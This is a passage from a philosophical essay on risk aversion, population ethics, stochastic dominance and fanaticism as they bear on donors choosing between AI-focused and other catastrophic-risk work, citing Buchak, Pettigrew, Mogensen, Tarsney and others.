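Risk aversion can also make a supporter of extinction act against their own aims. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, civilisation on Earth and on a second planet will either flourish or become a dystopia, with a 30% chance that both become dystopias. A person with r(p) = p² thinks the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of acquiring the technology to prevent civilisation on the second planet as well. But the rule favours ending humanity now, which scores −2 against −15.5 for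 waiting, so the person gives up a chance to stop a gamble they consider unacceptable. This happens because waiting introduces an intermediate outcome, which takes more weight away from the best result than from the worst.

Taking miserable futures seriously affects a funder's choice between AI-focused work and other catastrophic-risk work. A grant that prevents an extinction-level pandemic and changes nothing else is like the first donation in Pettigrew's model, so a cautious funder who accepted his numbers would not make it. An AI grant that makes a permanent dictatorship less likely is closer to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's direct programme and would rank high. AI-focused work that only prevents extinction would rank no higher than the pandemic grant.

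They also offer another explanation, that the lead hiker should turn back because people should not expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why extra caution seems out of place in some related cases. A doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, and someone may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. A funder who accepted this explanation would be wary of research that could start a pandemic or speed up dangerous AI, but would have no similar reason to avoid a harmless project that will probably fail.

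### People who may never exist

Buchak's principle and Pettigrew's second argument both rely on respecting the attitudes of the people affected. Mogensen thinks this idea gives no guidance when our actions determine who will exist.

Pettigrew combines a group's attitudes to risk into one risk function and applies it to total welfare. A donor could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and then add up the results. In the case of Ann and Bob, only this second method favours the policy they both want. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes supports the method.

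Pettigrew replied in 2023 that a donor needs to justify the choice of risk function to the people affected, but not the choice of policy. Mogensen is not persuaded. If Ann and Bob asked why they had not received the policy they both preferred, the donor could say only that the chosen policy maximised the risk-weighted total, which their preferred policy would also have done.

But nobody can work out how good a gamble is for a person who exists in only some of its outcomes. Someone born in the year 2500 has no welfare level in an outcome where humanity dies out in 2050. One response is to set their welfare in that outcome to zero. Mogensen does not find this credible and compares it to assigning a temperature to logic. Another response is to count only people who will exist whatever happens, which leaves out almost everyone in the long-run future.

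A third response is to calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare on the assumption that their population exists, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen shows that, under this method, adding a happy person can make a gamble worse. His example has three equally likely states, each with a different population, and the method assigns the gamble a value of 6.67. Adding one person with a life worth living to one of the states lowers the value to 4.56. This happens because the extra person gives two of the states the same population, so the method groups them and discounts twice for risk.

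Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our actions can change future people's attitudes to risk. They imagine a parent who could have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, who would certainly have a satisfactory life. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one would love risk. Whichever child the parent has, the choice is wrong by that child's attitude to risk, because the cautious child would favour waiting and the risk-loving child would favour the gamble.

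These problems do not arise for people alive today, who would be the main victims of a pandemic or an AI takeover in the next decade. But respecting their attitudes to risk may not change much. If a person cares only about whether they survive the decade, their risk function makes no difference, because there are just two outcomes. Their attitudes matter only when the choice also affects how long or how well they might live, as it does in Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery.

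### Background uncertainty

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* challenges risk aversion while assuming only that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. This principle is much weaker than a requirement to maximise expected value, and Buchak's rule also satisfies it.

A gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and losing one doesn't by itself dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing avoids any loss. But a donor who cares about the total value of the world must add the gamble's result to the value of everything else, which nobody knows. For any level of total value, success lifts the world to that level if it would otherwise have been up to two lives short, and failure drops the world below that level if it would otherwise have been less than one life above. The first range is twice as wide, so if the rest of the world's value is about equally likely to fall anywhere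 near that level, the gamble makes the world more likely to reach it. If this is true at every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

In this example, it is enough that the probability density of the background value never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. In general, Tarsney's result depends on four conditions:

- the donor cares about the total value of the world, and what the grant achieves adds to the rest;
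- the value of the rest is independent of the donor's choice and of how well the grant does;
- extreme values of the rest do not become improbable too quickly, which means that their probability falls no faster than exponentially;
- the uncertainty about the rest is large compared with what the grant could gain or lose.

A normal distribution fails the third condition because its tails thin too fast. Tarsney's example uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, with a 95% chance that the background lies within 500 lives of the centre. Suppose an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving two is above 25%. It dominates doing nothing once that chance is above about 25.23%, so even this modest uncertainty leaves only a narrow range in which caution could justify rejecting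 the option despite its positive expected value.

The same distribution can be applied to the worked example. At p = 0.5, putting everything into AI-focused work has a higher expected value than the 38.5% split. If the background were independent of timelines, putting everything into AI-focused work would also dominate the split once the distribution's 95% range extended more than about 140 points on either side of the centre. Everyone who cares about the total value of the world would then have to reject the split, however cautious they were.

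However, the background is not independent of timelines, because the date when AI arrives affects both how much AI grants achieve and how well the world goes without them. Suppose the short-timeline world is worse than the long-timeline world by a known gap, and the remaining uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution that is wide compared with the grants' effects. The table gives the gap as a fraction of the distance from the centre of that distribution to the edge of its 95% range.

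| Gap between the two worlds | Funding only other work dominates if p is below | Funding only AI-focused work dominates if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1/30 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 2/3 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

When p lies between the two thresholds, neither budget dominates, and the choice can still depend on the donor's attitude to risk. With a gap of one third, both Ord's forecast of about 0.2 and Kokotajlo's earlier forecast of about 0.5 fall in this range.

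A large funder of AI-focused work probably meets most of Tarsney's conditions. Many such funders care about total value, nobody can confidently rule out extremely good or bad backgrounds, and $100 million is small compared with the uncertainty about everything else. But the funder doesn't meet the independence condition when it chooses between work aimed at short timelines and work aimed at long ones. Tarsney's result is therefore a much stronger reason not to be risk-averse about whether individual projects succeed than about timelines.

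The result also applies to Pettigrew's argument. Suppose someone is uncertain about value that doesn't depend on humanity's fate, such as how life goes elsewhere in the universe. If that uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution whose 95% range extends at least about two thirds of the value of the long happy future on either side of its center, preventing extinction dominates hastening it on Pettigrew's numbers. Someone who counts all welfare everywhere could well be that uncertain, but someone who counts only human welfare can't appeal to this background uncertainty.

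### Tiny probabilities

If donors should be risk-neutral, they may have to spend everything on projects that are very unlikely to succeed. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision theory fanatical, roughly, when it lets low-probability outcomes dominate our decisions. Bostrom has suggested that the future could contain 10⁵² lives. Even a risk-neutral donor who gives that figure only a 1% chance of being right would have to value reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ at 10³⁰ lives.

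The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that such conclusions are hard to avoid. Someone could start with a sure gain and repeatedly exchange it for a gamble with 99.9% of the previous chance of winning and a vastly larger prize. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after about 27,600 of them the chance of winning is one in a trillion. If every exchange is an improvement, and a series of improvements must add up to an improvement, then this final gamble is better than the sure gain. To avoid that conclusion, one must either refuse an enormous increase in the prize at some step because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

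Hayden Wilkinson, another philosopher, defends fanaticism as the least bad of these options. He argues that people who reject it may have to let their decisions depend on events they can't affect, such as how happy people were in an ancient civilisation. They may even decline a long shot while knowing that they would choose it whatever they learned about those events. Many people will find this less troubling than giving up a certain rescue for a one-in-a-trillion chance, but it is still a drawback of refusing long shots.

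Tarsney proposes a middle way in which people may choose any option that isn't stochastically dominated. Background uncertainty then rules out most ordinary caution, but people may still decline extreme long shots. If that uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, a long shot can dominate a sure gain only if its chance of success is at least about three times the sure gain divided by the distance from the centre to the edge of the distribution's 95% range. If that distance is 500 lives and the alternative is to save one person for certain, the chance must be at least 0.6%, however large the prize. If the distance is 500 billion lives, the minimum falls to 6 in a trillion.

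Suppose a funder with $100 million can either save 20,000 lives for certain or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. For the existential-risk grant to dominate, the funder's 95% range for the total value of the world has to extend about six billion lives on either side of its midpoint. A funder who cares about that total is almost certainly more uncertain than this. On those figures, any such funder should make the grant, however cautious, as long as a world with survivors is better than one without.

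A donor with $1,000 who can buy a proportional share of either result needs the same six-billion-life range. Their donation would either save a fifth of a life on average or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. Evie, whose $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction, would need a range of about 6 × 10²³ lives. If she is permitted to choose the health charity, it is because she thinks existential-risk work achieves so little per dollar, not because she has little to give.

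A donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is also different from the chance that the catastrophe will happen. Ord has put the probability of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and in August 2022 users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in fifty. Risks of that size are too large to ignore, but the chance that one grant prevents a catastrophe may be tiny.

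Such chances add up across donors. If a thousand funders each have a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, together they have about a 1% chance. If each dismisses its own chance as negligible, they all pass up that 1%, much as Rio and Renzo do worse together by each playing safe. Someone who ignores very small probabilities may still prefer a health charity, but ignoring them is no reason to choose pandemic work over AI-focused work.
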